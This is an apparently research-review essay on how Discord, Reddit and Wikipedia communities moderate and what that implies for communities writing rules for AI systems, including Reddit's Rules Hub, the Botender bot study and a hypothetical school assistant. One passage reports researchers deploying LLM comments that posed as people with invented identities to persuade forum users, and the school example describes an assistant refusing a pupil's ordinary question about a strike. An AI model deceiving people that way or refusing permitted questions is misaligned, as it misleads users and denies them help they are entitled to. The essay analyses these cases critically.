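Moderators can usually reread an argument in a text channel, but speech in a voice channel leaves no record unless someone records it. Jiang (2020), in *Toward a Multi-stakeholder Perspective for Improving Online Content Moderation*, examined this problem through interviews with Discord moderators that Jiang and colleagues first published in 2019. Some users disrupted voice channels with loud, unpleasant noise, which neither moderators nor text filters could check afterwards. Moderators tried to get evidence by joining the channel, asking witnesses or making recordings, but they sometimes punished people based on hearsay or first impressions.

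Moderators have difficulty getting evidence of abuse in voice channels. Discord shows who is in a channel, so someone shouting abuse can stop when a moderator joins. Bots can record the conversation, but *Harmonizing the Cacophony with MIC* (2021) points out that in some places this requires the speakers' consent.

Witnesses in a voice channel may be friends with one another. Suppose three of them report a man for using a slur, and he denies it. If moderators always believe the larger group, any three people can get an enemy banned, but if they always demand proof, a man who did use the slur can carry on. Moderators rarely face this choice in text channels. Speech recognition has improved a good deal since Jiang's interviews, so a bot could now keep a written record of a voice channel, but members would have to accept having their casual conversations constantly transcribed.

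Members sometimes enforce norms in voice channels themselves. In *Teen Vigilance* (2026), a teenager describes joining these channels with friends so they could look out for one another. When one of them was about to reveal where they lived, the others would shout or play a seagull sound. This worked immediately, and nobody had to judge the case later.

### Borrowed moderators during Pride Month

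In June 2021 Discord helped LGBTQ+ servers bring in about 60 experienced volunteer moderators from elsewhere. These communities attract more hate during Pride Month, and their own teams could not always keep up. The volunteers, who became known as Pride Mods, temporarily joined servers that had asked for help, which together had more than a million users. *Pride and Professionalization in Volunteer Moderation* (Seering, Dym and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 11 of the moderators involved and the Discord employee who coordinated them.

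The servers that received help reported that they could cope better with the attacks. The volunteers also adapted better than Seering and colleagues had expected. Research on how moderators learn their work had led the team to expect trouble, since outsiders would have little time to learn each server's customs. For example, a word that is a slur in one place can be a friendly joke in an LGBTQ+ server.

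This qualifies Seering's earlier argument that good moderation depends on local knowledge. Experienced people can evidently learn enough of it quickly, at least when local moderators guide them. Many attacks by outsiders may also be easy to recognise, whereas judging a quarrel between two regular members requires more knowledge of their history. Some of the moderators who planned the effort already ran large LGBTQ+ servers, so they were familiar with the subject.

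The evidence comes from participants, with no comparison to similar servers that received no help. The researchers also considered it an ethical concern that the project relied on unpaid people to solve a problem on a company's product. Still, it is a good example of a platform helping communities without overruling them, since the volunteers went only to servers that had invited them.

### What researchers can count

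There is little evidence about how Discord communities govern themselves. Most of it comes from interviews, usually with moderators, and nobody knows how often moderators ban people unfairly. Fairness is hard to measure even with Reddit's moderation logs, and private Discord servers leave no public record.

Recent quantitative studies of public servers do not fill this gap. *Discord Unveiled* (2025) presents a very large collection of messages from public servers between 2015 and 2024. Researchers can use it to study what people talked about, but not to identify messages that moderators had already deleted. To count removals, they would have to copy messages as they appeared, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues did with comments on Reddit. Even then, they could not easily tell whether a moderator or the author had deleted a message, and they would need the audit log to identify bans and the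 stated reasons for them.

*Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2025) compares servers that supported the two main parties. Users of Republican-aligned servers posted about twice as many messages each, and the messages were significantly more toxic. The difference in toxicity may also reflect how the servers were moderated. If two servers attract equally rude people but only one has strict moderators, the messages left on that server will look more polite.

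An owner could help researchers by letting them read the audit log and a sample of appeals. Members would have to know, since their messages might be private. The owners most likely to agree would probably be those with the least to hide, but researchers could still learn how often moderators give reasons and how often someone other than the original moderator reviews a ban.

### When leaving is a remedy

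Without elections or independent appeals, a member's main protection against a bad owner is the freedom to leave. Kim and colleagues interviewed 25 Discord users aged 15 to 24 between July and September 2024. The users valued being able to control how much they took part, by reading quietly before speaking, getting to know people gradually and withdrawing when they wanted to. Many public servers let people read open channels before joining. Members can also mute a server or appear offline to step back without leaving.

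The same people valued servers that lasted, where they could recognise others and build up a shared history. These ties also make a server hard to leave. Eleven of the 25 said they had formed close, lasting friendships on Discord. Two close friends can leave together and keep talking through private messages, but someone with thirty casual acquaintances will probably lose touch with most of them by leaving, even if meeting them every evening was the main reason to be there.

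The researchers interviewed only people who had made at least one friend on Discord, recruiting them through contacts from earlier studies and flyers at one university. They acknowledged that the sample could not represent people whose main experience was failure or harm. Such people would know most about leaving a server because of a bad owner.

Leaving is a good remedy when a server has close substitutes. *Addressing interpersonal harm in online gaming communities* (2022) reports more than 2,000 active servers tagged with the game Overwatch. A player who thinks one of them has unfair moderators can find teammates in another that evening, so an owner who wants a lively server has a reason to treat members well.

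Leaving is harder when a whole group would have to move together. Suppose 200 members dislike the owner, and each would move to a new server if 50 others went first. All of them would be better off elsewhere, but nobody goes first. Someone could post a plan to move together, but the owner can delete the post and ban its author. In *Implicit Feudalism* (2021), an essay published by the University of Colorado Boulder, Schneider similarly argued that leaving is not as easy as it sounds if the people you need are all in one place.

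An official server can be even harder to replace. One teenager interviewed by Yoon and colleagues said that his server gave out monthly codes for in-game rewards, and that far fewer people would be there without them. A rival server could copy its channels and rules but not its relationship with the developers. Members may therefore put up with poor moderation, and even if many leave, the owner keeps the server's main attraction.

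Banned members cannot threaten to leave. They lose more when they are banned from the only official server than from one of 2,000 similar ones, so an independent appeal matters most on the official server. The business that endorses that server could hear appeals, since its staff usually did not impose the ban. The person it paid to read them would need to know the community well enough to tell an insult from a joke.

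## Communities that write the rules for an AI system

Reddit now lets some moderators use an LLM to tell insults from jokes. The moderators write a rule in ordinary language, and the LLM judges whether a post breaks it. In an experiment on Discord, members of six servers worked together to write instructions for a bot. Most communities have far less control over AI systems and can decide only whether their members may post AI-generated content.

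### Rules about AI content

For *AI Rules?* (2024), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the posted rules of public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They used an LLM to find rules about AI, after adjusting its instructions until its labels agreed well with those of human readers. Only 1.2% of the 227,737 English-language subreddits in both collections had such a rule in November 2024, but that was more than double the share in July 2023.

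Few subreddits have a rule on AI, partly because most post no rules. In the full 2024 sample of 307,543 subreddits, about a third had posted rules, and about 4% of those had a rule on AI. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, 17% had one. This fits the general pattern on Reddit, where large communities adopt more rules of every kind. The figures are almost two years old, and the share with a rule on AI has probably risen since.

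AI rules were most common in forums about art and celebrities and less common in forums for social support. They covered images more often than text, and moderators most often cited quality and authenticity as reasons for them. Some rules banned AI content outright, some allowed exceptions, and some only required people to disclose it. It is unclear why support forums had fewer AI rules. Their moderators may have seen less AI content, or they may not have wanted to turn away someone who used a chatbot to describe a painful experience.

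The same team had earlier interviewed moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), and the moderators' worries varied with the purpose of their forum. A moderator of r/food was most concerned about lower quality, and a moderator of r/AskHistorians about inaccurate answers. A moderator of r/politics feared that AI content would strain relationships between members. r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories, banned anyone who used AI. Other moderators thought uses of AI ranged from harmless to damaging and judged each case on its details.

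In all these communities, moderators made rules that bound the members but not the companies that make LLMs. A subreddit can forbid machine-written stories, but it cannot make a chatbot refuse to write them or mark them as its own. Moderators therefore have to guess from the text. Strict moderators will ban some people who write stiffly or in a second language, and lenient ones will miss a good deal of machine-written text.

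### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich showed how much moderators can miss. The debating forum r/ChangeMyView banned bots and undisclosed AI content. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers deliberately broke this rule to test whether LLMs could change people's minds. They posted more than a thousand LLM-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary members. Some comments included invented identities, such as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To tailor some of the arguments, the researchers had an LLM guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts.

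The moderators, who learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards, informed members in April 2025 and said they would have refused permission if asked. The researchers replied that the risk of machine persuasion was important enough to justify the study, and that people would have behaved differently if they had known. Atreja and colleagues gave a similar reason for not telling banned users about their experiment on r/pics, but they had the moderators' consent, whereas the Zurich researchers had no consent from anyone in the community.

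According to an unpublished draft, the LLMs' comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. If this is roughly right, members had a practical as well as a moral reason for the rule, since people who come to argue with one another may not want to argue with a program that tailors its arguments to their profiles.

The moderators had little power over the people responsible. They could remove comments and ban accounts, but they could not discipline a university employee. They complained to the university, whose ethics committee formally warned the lead researcher but at first did not stop publication. The researchers dropped their plan to publish after Reddit threatened legal action. The community had made the rule itself but needed the platform's help to enforce it against outsiders.

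### Wikipedia and machine-written text

Wikipedia's editors had more influence over an AI system because the Wikimedia Foundation itself proposed using it. In June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial of machine-written summaries, which would appear above some articles for mobile users who opted in. Many editors objected that the summaries could contain errors and would damage Wikipedia's reputation for text written and checked by people. The Foundation soon paused the trial. Editors had no formal veto, but the Foundation depends on their work, as it did when it gave way over the ban on Fram.

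Editors of the English Wikipedia have also made their own rules about text from LLMs. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to quickly delete pages that showed clear signs of unreviewed LLM output, such as references to works that do not exist and leftover chatbot remarks addressed to the user. In March 2026 they prohibited using LLMs to generate or rewrite article text, with limited exceptions for copyediting and translation.

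The earlier rule is easier to enforce because it concerns defects in the text. Any editor can check whether a cited book exists, and an administrator can give a nonexistent book as the reason for deleting a page. The 2026 prohibition concerns how someone produced the text, which a careful person can conceal. It may still help honest editors understand what the community expects.

Both rules bind people who edit English Wikipedia. They have no effect on a company whose chatbot summarises Wikipedia articles on its own site, even if editors would never have allowed the summary on Wikipedia.

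### How Reddit's Rules Hub works

Rules Hub, the optional tool that Reddit opened to newly created communities in August 2026, gives moderators some control over what an LLM does. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, presented it as a response to AutoModerator's faults. He called the older program "hard to learn, hard to maintain" and too dependent on matching keywords, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules* (2026). Few people on a typical team understood AutoModerator, so the one member who did could end up deciding how a rule worked in practice.

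In the cycling forum, a moderator could replace the clumsy filter for "thief" with "Do not insult other members. Complaints about bicycle thieves are fine." An LLM would then judge whether each post breaks the intent of that rule. Any moderator can read and correct a rule written this way, which should spread the work of writing rules across more of the team.

In its announcement, which Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, quotes, Reddit said that moderators choose which rules the system enforces. They also choose what happens when it finds a violation:

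- it can send the post to the queue that moderators read
- it can filter the post, which on Reddit normally means hiding it until a moderator has looked at it
- it can remove the post without waiting for anyone

Before switching a rule on, moderators can test it on older posts. Afterwards they can read logs to see why the system acted.

The choice between review and removal matters a great deal because rule-breaking is usually rare, so even an LLM that seems accurate can mark more harmless comments than violations. Suppose that a forum gets 5,000 comments a day and 100 of them break the rule against insults. An LLM that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly marks 2% of the other 4,900 would mark 98 comments that broke no rule. Automatic removal would delete those 98 comments every day, while review would give the moderators 188 comments to read and allow them to let the 98 through.

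Review helps only if the moderators disagree with the LLM when it is wrong. IBTimes UK cites research from the Wharton School in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time. If moderators accepted the LLM's mistakes at that rate, about 78 of the 98 harmless comments would still be removed. The Wharton figure is not about moderators, who may be more sceptical. But moderators who spend only a few seconds on each item have little time to form their own view.

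Testing a rule on older posts should reduce these errors. A team could run the rule over last month's comments, find that it marks friendly teasing, and add a sentence to permit teasing. However, a moderator who checks only the comments the LLM marked will not see the insults it missed. A rule tuned to last month's comments may also do worse on next month's, especially once people learn to phrase insults so that the LLM does not mark them. Testing also requires moderators to agree on which comments should be marked, and they often disagree.

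The test might expose such disagreements before they affect anyone. Many members of r/ChangeMyView did not know what standard their moderators applied. For an LLM to follow that standard, somebody has to write it down. A moderation team that also published the text it gives the LLM would tell community members more than many teams do now.

### What the trial can establish

Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities, including members of its Mod Council Network, a group that the company consults. The trial was wide, but the reports on the launch do not include an error rate, the number of people who appealed, how often moderators reversed the LLM's decisions, or how many communities chose automatic removal. Moderators who agree to test a company's new tool may also be more favourable to it than other moderators, and more willing to spend time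 correcting it.

According to Android Authority, Reddit says Rules Hub is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit eventually wants Rules Hub and two other tools to take over enforcement from AutoModerator, which would keep its other functions. Reddit promised not to change any existing enforcement until it had tested the replacements with moderators.

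Some moderators seem to doubt that Rules Hub will work for them. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, quotes one who said that it could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules and that AutoModerator was "load bearing". Scott also reports that a Reddit vice president conceded Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. This is weak evidence, since the article is a newsletter that appears to be largely machine-written, and one moderator's experience may be unusual. But the complaint is plausible. Whether a post breaks the r/pics rule about calling a picture one's own depends on who took the picture, which an LLM cannot learn from the title.

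### Who controls the LLM on Reddit

In Rules Hub, moderators write the rules and decide how far to trust the LLM. Members have to follow the rules but have no vote on them and no power over the moderators who write them. A moderator who has always made rules alone can still do so, now in plainer language. The logs are also for moderators, so members may still have to ask why their post disappeared.

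If an LLM removes posts automatically, a moderator who hears an appeal could have less reason to be defensive, because they may be the first person to consider the case. They may still be protective of a rule they wrote. There may also be far more appeals to read, and volunteers already leave many unanswered.

Reddit chooses the LLM and can change it, so a rule that a team of moderators spent weeks refining might produce different decisions even though its wording is the same. Moderators also cannot use Rules Hub to allow what the sitewide Content Policy forbids.

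The LLM interprets a vague rule according to its training, which moderators do not control. If they write only "be respectful", the LLM applies its own standard of respect, which may be stricter or looser than the forum's. Moderators can correct this by adding detail to the rule. A forum for gay men, for example, could add that members may call each other names that would be slurs elsewhere. Such a correction works only if the LLM follows it, and moderators cannot write one for a difference that no one has noticed, such as a tendency to judge one dialect as ruder than another.

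In principle, a team that disliked Reddit's LLM could use a bot based on another company's, but this may become harder. Reddit is gradually restricting outside access to its data and will require outside apps to move to its own Developer Platform, though it has not set a deadline. It has a $1 million programme to help the apps' makers. The Next Web expects that all the automation Reddit trusts will eventually run inside its own system. Reddit has a legitimate interest in stopping others from collecting its users' posts without permission, but the change also means that a community that wants a different AI moderator will need Reddit's approval.

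Reddit's aims may differ from its moderators'. Hutchinson quotes Reddit as wanting communities to rely less on account age and karma, a score based on other users' votes. Moderators often block new or low-scoring accounts to keep out spammers and people they have banned. Reddit is right that these filters also shut out genuine newcomers, who benefit both the company and the forum. A small forum that values familiar members over growth might reasonably keep its filters.

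### How Botender works

Members have a more direct part in Botender, software for designing a bot that answers messages on a Discord server. Kuo, Liu and colleagues (*Botender*, 2026) built it because most communities use bots made by outsiders, who often do not understand a particular community's needs. Communities that build their own usually depend on the few members who can write code. With Botender, members write instructions in plain language.

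A bot made with Botender performs a list of tasks, each with a trigger that describes when the bot should respond and an action that describes what it should do. A group of friends who play games together created a task to calm tempers. Its trigger was "Detect angry or aggressive language", and its action was to behave like an old cowboy soothing his horse.

To add a task like this, a member opens a proposal with a title, a short description and usually a first version of the trigger and action. Botender announces the proposal on Discord and opens a thread for discussion. Anyone with access can edit the text, and the software keeps an edit history, as Wikipedia does.

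Botender then generates test cases, each made up of an imaginary message and the reply the bot would give. It looks for wording that is ambiguous, too narrow, or could harm the community in ways its author did not intend. For each kind of problem, one LLM finds a doubtful phrase, another writes a message to expose the problem, and a third checks whether the bot's reply shows it. A final LLM picks the five most useful cases.

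In the cowboy task, for example, "aggressive" is ambiguous. Botender might generate a message in which one player promises to destroy another in that evening's match, and the bot might try to calm him down. Some members would find this funny and others tiresome. They could mark the reply as good or bad, then rewrite the trigger to exclude boasts about a game. Botender would rerun the saved cases so members could see whether the new wording had made a reply they liked worse.

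Members must judge at least one test case before they save an edit or vote for a proposal. By default, a proposal needs three votes in favour. Once it has them, any participant can put the change into effect, and Botender notifies the others.

Kuo and colleagues first checked whether these cases were better than ordinary ones. They showed each of 90 people with experience of online groups one of nine sets of bot instructions, along with five cases from Botender and five from a simpler generator. Most thought Botender's cases revealed more ways to improve the instructions. The difference for individual cases was modest, with an average rating on this question of 4.1 for Botender's cases and 3.5 for the others. These people were judging bots they would never have to use themselves, so the researchers also tried the software in real communities.

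### Five days on six servers

Kuo and colleagues recruited 31 active members or administrators from six Discord servers, each of which used Botender for five days.

| Server | Members | Participants | Proposals | Tasks put into use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 32 | 18 |
| Fans of an indie band | 17 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Research lab | 27 | 6 | 23 | 10 |
| Gaming community | 50 | 6 | 37 | 17 |
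| Friends who play games | 66 | 5 | 28 | 16 |
| Student hackathon club | 429 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| **Total** | **594** | **31** | **137** | **69** |

The participants produced a good deal in five days, but the researchers paid them $100 each, asked each of them to create or edit a proposal every day, and required each group to put at least three tasks into use. The band's fans and the hackathon club each put four into use. About three quarters of the tasks came from the three servers for friends and gaming, where people had the most freedom to be silly. One task posted an animated picture of a suspicious look whenever somebody said something questionable.

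Other tasks were practical. The band's bot told people where to buy records and shirts, and the lab's bot explained how to get access to the building. Relatively few of the examples Kuo and colleagues print involve a serious question about how members should treat one another.

Someone in the gaming community proposed a task for the bot that mentioned religion. Some participants found this controversial and could not tell from the instructions alone how the bot would handle the subject. They could read its replies in the test cases, so they did not have to trust the proposer's assurances. One participant said the replies were appropriate and "did not step out of line", and the group eventually agreed to put the task into use.

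The same procedure could also make a group doubt a proposal. One of the close friends proposed a "gaslighting bot", presumably as a joke. The others hesitated to approve it after seeing that its replies generally dismissed people's feelings. A proposal may seem less amusing when people imagine getting such a reply while upset.

On average, participants agreed that the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture (6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7) and that they could easily collaborate (6.0). All but one wanted to keep using Botender. They rated the test cases somewhat lower for revealing disagreements (5.5) than for suggesting improvements (6.3). Members of the band's server said they had hardly disagreed about anything.

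These ratings came from the people who designed the bot, and people tend to like what they have made. Kuo and colleagues did not survey the roughly 560 other members, who were subject to the bot but had no part in designing it. Five days is also too short to tell whether people would keep reading proposals and voting once the novelty wore off and the payment stopped. PolicyKit's designers left the same question open about their elections and juries.

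### Three votes and 429 members

The effect of the default three-vote threshold depended on the size of the group. The band's server had three participants, so each of them had a veto. In a group of six, half the participants could pass a change, and under the rule as Kuo and colleagues describe it, the change would pass even if the other half voted against it. On the hackathon club's server, three people, less than 1% of the 429 members the bot answered, could change it.

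A server can raise the threshold, but that makes changes harder to pass. If the club required a majority of all its members, 215 people would have to vote before the bot could give out a new link. The researchers call it an open question how to make the procedure work for larger communities, such as a Wikimedia Discord server with nearly 10,000 members. They suggest dividing the work, so that people who know the community well revise proposals while others contribute test cases. This might save time, but somebody would have to decide who knows the community well.

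### What the six communities could not change

Every group wrote instructions for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The groups could tell it to be kind, rude or sad like a country song, but OpenAI had trained it and decided what it would refuse. Participants' wishes do not seem to have seriously conflicted with those decisions, perhaps because they mostly wanted greetings, jokes and information. A server with more unusual values might have had more trouble.

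GPT-4.1 also produced the test cases. Participants could write their own, but 95% of the 800 cases they saved came from Botender, and 59% of edits responded to a specific case. The model therefore strongly influenced which problems the groups discussed. If it fails to recognise that a remark is hurtful, it may reply badly and also fail to generate a case that would reveal the problem. Botender generates cases using a general description of the community's tone. Communities can replace this description, but none of the six did.

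Members never voted on some decisions about priorities. If a message matches the triggers of two tasks, an LLM selects the one it rates as more relevant. Suppose an angry player asks how to report a cheat, and the server has one task for calming people and another for answering questions. The members have approved both tasks, but the LLM's selection determines whether the player gets sympathy or information. One participant asked for test cases to reveal such conflicts in advance.

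The bot also received only one message at a time, with the name of the channel, and gave a single reply. It could not read the earlier conversation, store a member's birthday or block a message. This seriously limits a bot's ability to apply local norms, because Seering's case for community moderation depends on context. A bot that receives only "you idiot" has no evidence that the two people have been joking for an hour. Members can give it general information about the community, but not about what has just happened. These limits came from the first version of the software. Kuo and colleagues expect that later versions could do more, although members may worry about misuse if a bot can read more of their conversations or punish people.

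Botender's code is public, so a community could replace GPT-4.1 with another model or rewrite the parts of the software that members cannot normally edit. Either change would require a programmer, so the community would again depend on the few technically skilled members whose influence Botender was supposed to reduce. Changing the model would also replace OpenAI's decisions with another developer's.

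### The administrator's position

Kuo and colleagues warn that their software can hardly overcome a community's existing power relations. Only an administrator can install Botender, and only administrators can enter the channel where people discuss proposals until they let others in. In a research lab, students may hesitate to vote against something their professor wants, whatever the voting threshold. The small, close groups in the study were probably the easiest places for shared control to work.

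The one participant who did not want to continue with Botender had higher administrative rights than others in the gaming community, and thought they should be able to remove a task without waiting for votes. This objection has some merit, because an administrator should not have to find two other people who are awake to stop a bot that starts insulting newcomers at night. An emergency power to suspend a task until the group can vote would meet that need without letting one person permanently overrule a decision.

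The researchers point out that the existing settings would let a server lower the threshold to one vote and have a single administrator do all the editing. They prefer a democratic arrangement and made it the default, but whoever runs the server can change it, or remove the bot after losing a vote.

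## How far the record applies to control over AI values

Communities have little direct experience of controlling an AI system. Moderation has a much longer record, but using it to predict what would happen if communities set AI values takes an inference with three premises:

1. Moderators and the people who would set a community's AI values hold the same kind of power.
2. The communities that researchers have studied are a fair sample of those that would use this power.
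3. The conditions that shaped the outcomes of moderation would persist.

If all three are true, communities that control AI values should get similar results. Members would mostly accept the rules, rule-makers would be hard to remove, appeals would be weak, and a faction would occasionally take over.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*. They argue that AI developers should work with online communities to learn what people value, because surveys and paid raters supply opinions formed outside any real situation, and averaging those opinions can produce a model that suits nobody. A community, in their view, has a shared purpose, keeps revising its rules and is small enough to settle disagreements. In one of their hypothetical examples, members of a mental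 health forum cannot agree on which topics are harmful, but they do agree to put warnings on posts about past struggles and to remove posts that encourage harmful behaviour now.

Zent and colleagues propose communities as places for future experiments, and do not claim that past moderation predicts how community control of AI would go. They also count subreddit moderators among the people with legitimate authority to weigh competing values. The record gives some reason to doubt that moderators have this legitimacy, since members rarely choose them, and on r/ChangeMyView members often disagreed with their decisions.

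Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also thought that AI researchers had much to learn from social media. They recommended borrowing as much as possible from communities that work well, such as Wikipedia, and as little as possible from broken ones. Using the record as a source of designs is more modest than using it to make forecasts, which have to count the broken communities too.

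### Deleting a post and shaping an answer

Leibo and colleagues described a chatbot as having its own moderation problem, because it must judge whether what it is about to say suits its audience. Someone who writes a chatbot's instructions is therefore doing something like a moderator's job, deciding what is acceptable for other people under a company's authority. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) write in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that LLMs process instructions in order of rank, starting with the model developer's, then those of the business that built the application, then the user's. A community's rules are supposed to take effect only where they agree with the instructions ranked above them, much as a subreddit's rules cannot override Reddit's Content Policy.

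Control over an AI's values can be harder to notice than control over members' posts. Suppose the moderators of a cycling forum dislike a local bicycle shop. If they delete a post that recommends it, the author knows what they wrote and may notice that it is gone. If the moderators instead tell the forum's AI assistant never to mention the shop, a member who asks where to get a wheel repaired receives a helpful list of four other shops. Nobody notices the omission, because no member's post was removed.

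This makes control over an assistant more like control over an encyclopedia than over a forum, so Croatian Wikipedia is a better precedent than r/pics. But everyone who looked up Jasenovac on Croatian Wikipedia at a given time read the same article, and critics could compare it with the English one. An assistant's answers are usually private and vary with the question.

In one respect, though, an assistant is easier to check than a human moderator, who can't be rerun. An outsider with access could ask the assistant about bicycle repairs a hundred times with the moderators' instructions and a hundred times without them, then count how often each shop appears. But the test requires the instructions, which Neumann and colleagues note some moderators may not want to disclose in case people find ways around them.

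Control over AI values is also less reliable than a moderator's power. A moderator who deletes a post succeeds every time, but an LLM may misread an instruction, or a user may trick it into ignoring one. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a written prompt alone cannot guarantee how a model will behave. The premise about power is therefore only partly true, because people who set AI values can influence more of what members read, with less chance of detection, but have less control over the result.

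### Which communities researchers could study

Communities that collapse early often leave nothing to study. Suppose people start 100 communities, 40 with bad moderators and 60 with good ones. Within a year, three quarters of the badly run communities and a third of the well-run ones close. A researcher who arrives afterwards finds 10 badly run communities and 40 well-run ones, and concludes that 20% of communities have bad moderators, when the true figure was 40%.

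Publicity has the opposite effect. Journalists and researchers investigated Croatian Wikipedia because it had gone wrong, but they paid no such attention to hundreds of language editions without such problems. The famous cases can show how a capture works, but they are poor evidence of how often captures happen.

Much of the evidence also comes from large English-language communities. *Federating Governance* (Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong, 2026) offers a partial check, using 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. The servers ranged from a single user to more than two million, and about a third of the rules were in languages other than English. Rules against problematic content such as harassment, hate speech and illegal material dominated on servers of every size, and larger servers had longer rules that were harder to read. Other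 researchers found a similar pattern on Reddit, so the growth of rulebooks is probably not limited to large English-language forums. However, the study covered posted rules but not their enforcement, and it left out servers with no posted rules.

Few of the communities in the record are democracies. *Modular Politics* (2020) reviewed earlier research and concluded that democratic governance of online communities is possible but "difficult and rare". The record is therefore mostly about founders and the people they appoint. If a community elected a committee to write its AI system's instructions, Wikipedia would be one of the few large precedents.

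Perhaps the most important bias is that the members chose to join and could leave if they disliked the rules. Zent and colleagues define an online community by its shared identity and norms, and say that ChatGPT's users are not one. A school's pupils or a town's residents may not be a community in this sense either, because they share a place but were not brought there by shared views.

### Leaving, outsiders and tireless enforcement

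Some proposals for community AI rely on members' freedom to leave. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) would have communities train and own their models. Bankers who disliked the model representing bankers in general could form a group called "bankers for Bitcoin" and make their own. The same work warns that models run by political parties to inform citizens could create echo chambers.

Leibo and colleagues connect this freedom to Charles Tiebout's economic model, in which people improve public services by moving to places that suit them. If people could move easily between communities, each with its own AI system, they might sort themselves into groups with standards they liked. But Leibo and colleagues doubt that people with close ties to a community could move so easily.

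An experiment by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works to give the public more influence over AI, suggests that community control matters most where people cannot leave. CIP's *Community Models* describes how three groups wrote principles for a chatbot: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian social media influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The chatbot compared each draft answer with the group's principles and revised it before replying. All three groups finished the process, but many participants hardly used the chatbot afterwards. For personal tasks, they could get what they wanted by asking an ordinary chatbot.

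CIP concluded that collective control would be more useful for a school district's AI tutors, a hospital's system for deciding which patients to see first, or a state court's legal tools. No individual can change how these systems behave by rewording a request. A forum with bad rules may lose its members, but pupils and patients cannot easily leave. Evidence from communities that people could leave is therefore likely to make community control look safer than it would be in the settings CIP recommends.

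These systems would also affect people outside the group that wrote the rules. The former prisoners wanted their chatbot to put legal advice ahead of contact with a parole officer, because things they said could reach parole agents. CIP thought outside experts would have been unlikely to think of this, which supports Seering's case for local knowledge. But if a parole department wrote the instructions for a chatbot that its parolees had to use, it might want contact with the parole officer to come first, and it could also call itself a community with local knowledge.

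The harm may also fall on people who never use the system. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say there is no single answer to whether the company behind the model should prevent this. The Wikimedia Foundation faced a similar choice over Croatian Wikipedia and left it to volunteers for years.

Enforcement would also change, because an LLM could apply a rule to every case and explain each decision, which an overworked volunteer cannot do. It may be more even-handed than a moderator with friends in the forum, if nobody tells it who is asking.

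But volunteers' fatigue also limits the damage a bad rule can do. The administrators of Croatian Wikipedia had to watch for new edits on LGBT subjects and delete them repeatedly. Someone who controlled an assistant's instructions might get the same effect with one sentence, without helpers who could object or resign. Neumann and colleagues add that people who let an LLM apply their rules lose expertise about their community. They may also rewrite the rules to suit what the LLM can follow. Over time, fewer members would be able to tell when the LLM was wrong.

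### A school committee

Suppose a secondary school requires its 800 pupils to use an AI assistant for some of their homework. A committee of three teachers, two parents and two pupils writes the assistant's instructions. After a heated lesson, the committee adds: "Do not discuss controversial political subjects. Refer the pupil to a teacher." A girl whose mother works at a local factory is writing about a strike there. She asks the assistant why the workers walked out, and it tells her to speak to her teacher.

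**Who makes the rules?** The committee wrote the sentence, but the LLM classified the strike as controversial. The company that sold the assistant to the school may have added its own instructions that take priority over the committee's. The girl cannot tell which of the three caused the refusal, and the committee may not know either.

**Who can remove the rule-makers?** If the head teacher appointed the committee, pupils and parents are in much the same position as members of a subreddit, except that a school usually answers to a public authority or a governing board that can step in. It would still be a concern if the committee chose its own successors and had no written limits on its power, since these conditions seem to have made Croatian Wikipedia vulnerable. In an essay on social media companies, Schneider (2024) suggested that users could be chosen at random and paid to help govern.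 Choosing and paying school committee members this way would make it harder for a group of friends to keep the seats, and the school would not need to find volunteers.

**Who hears appeals?** The girl at least knows that the assistant refused. If it had been told to answer political questions briefly and change the subject, she would have received a thin answer and had no obvious reason to complain. Neumann and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest such decisions, and that LLMs should only help humans make them because an LLM cannot take responsibility. A deputy head who does not sit on the committee could hear the appeal.

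A successful appeal could do more good in the school than on Reddit, where moderators have to lift wrongful bans one at a time. If each pupil asks 20 questions a week, the assistant gives 16,000 answers, and a rule that wrongly blocks 1% of them causes 160 refusals. Nobody has time to review each one, but the committee can prevent most of them at once by correcting the rule's wording. For the same reason, a carelessly worded rule does more harm in the school.

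**What does a member lose by leaving?** The girl could change schools, but that is a lot to give up over a homework assistant. She would probably use another chatbot at home instead, if her family could afford one and the school allowed it. Hirschman's worry applies, because the families with the most money and confidence may be the first to find an alternative. The committee would then hear fewer complaints, mostly from people with less influence.

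An elected committee could still mistreat a minority. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that votes on whether to allow a mosque when 80% of residents think Islam is a false religion that sends people to hell. He expects the town to vote against the mosque, and he objects to giving local majorities that much control over how other people live.

CIP tried to prevent this with a method called group-aware consensus. Software sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and a principle passes only if it has high support in every group. Suppose the school's pupils fall into groups of 640 and 160, and 90% of the larger group and 5% of the smaller one support a proposal that the assistant should not explain evolution. The proposal would win an ordinary vote with 584 of 800 pupils, or 73%, but it fails under CIP's method.

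A drawback of the method is that, by protecting each group from the other, it leaves the most disputed subjects to the assistant's developer. A proposal that the assistant should explain evolution fully would also fail, because the larger group opposes it. The committee would then have no rule on evolution, and the assistant would do whatever its developer trained it to do.

### An assistant that members correct

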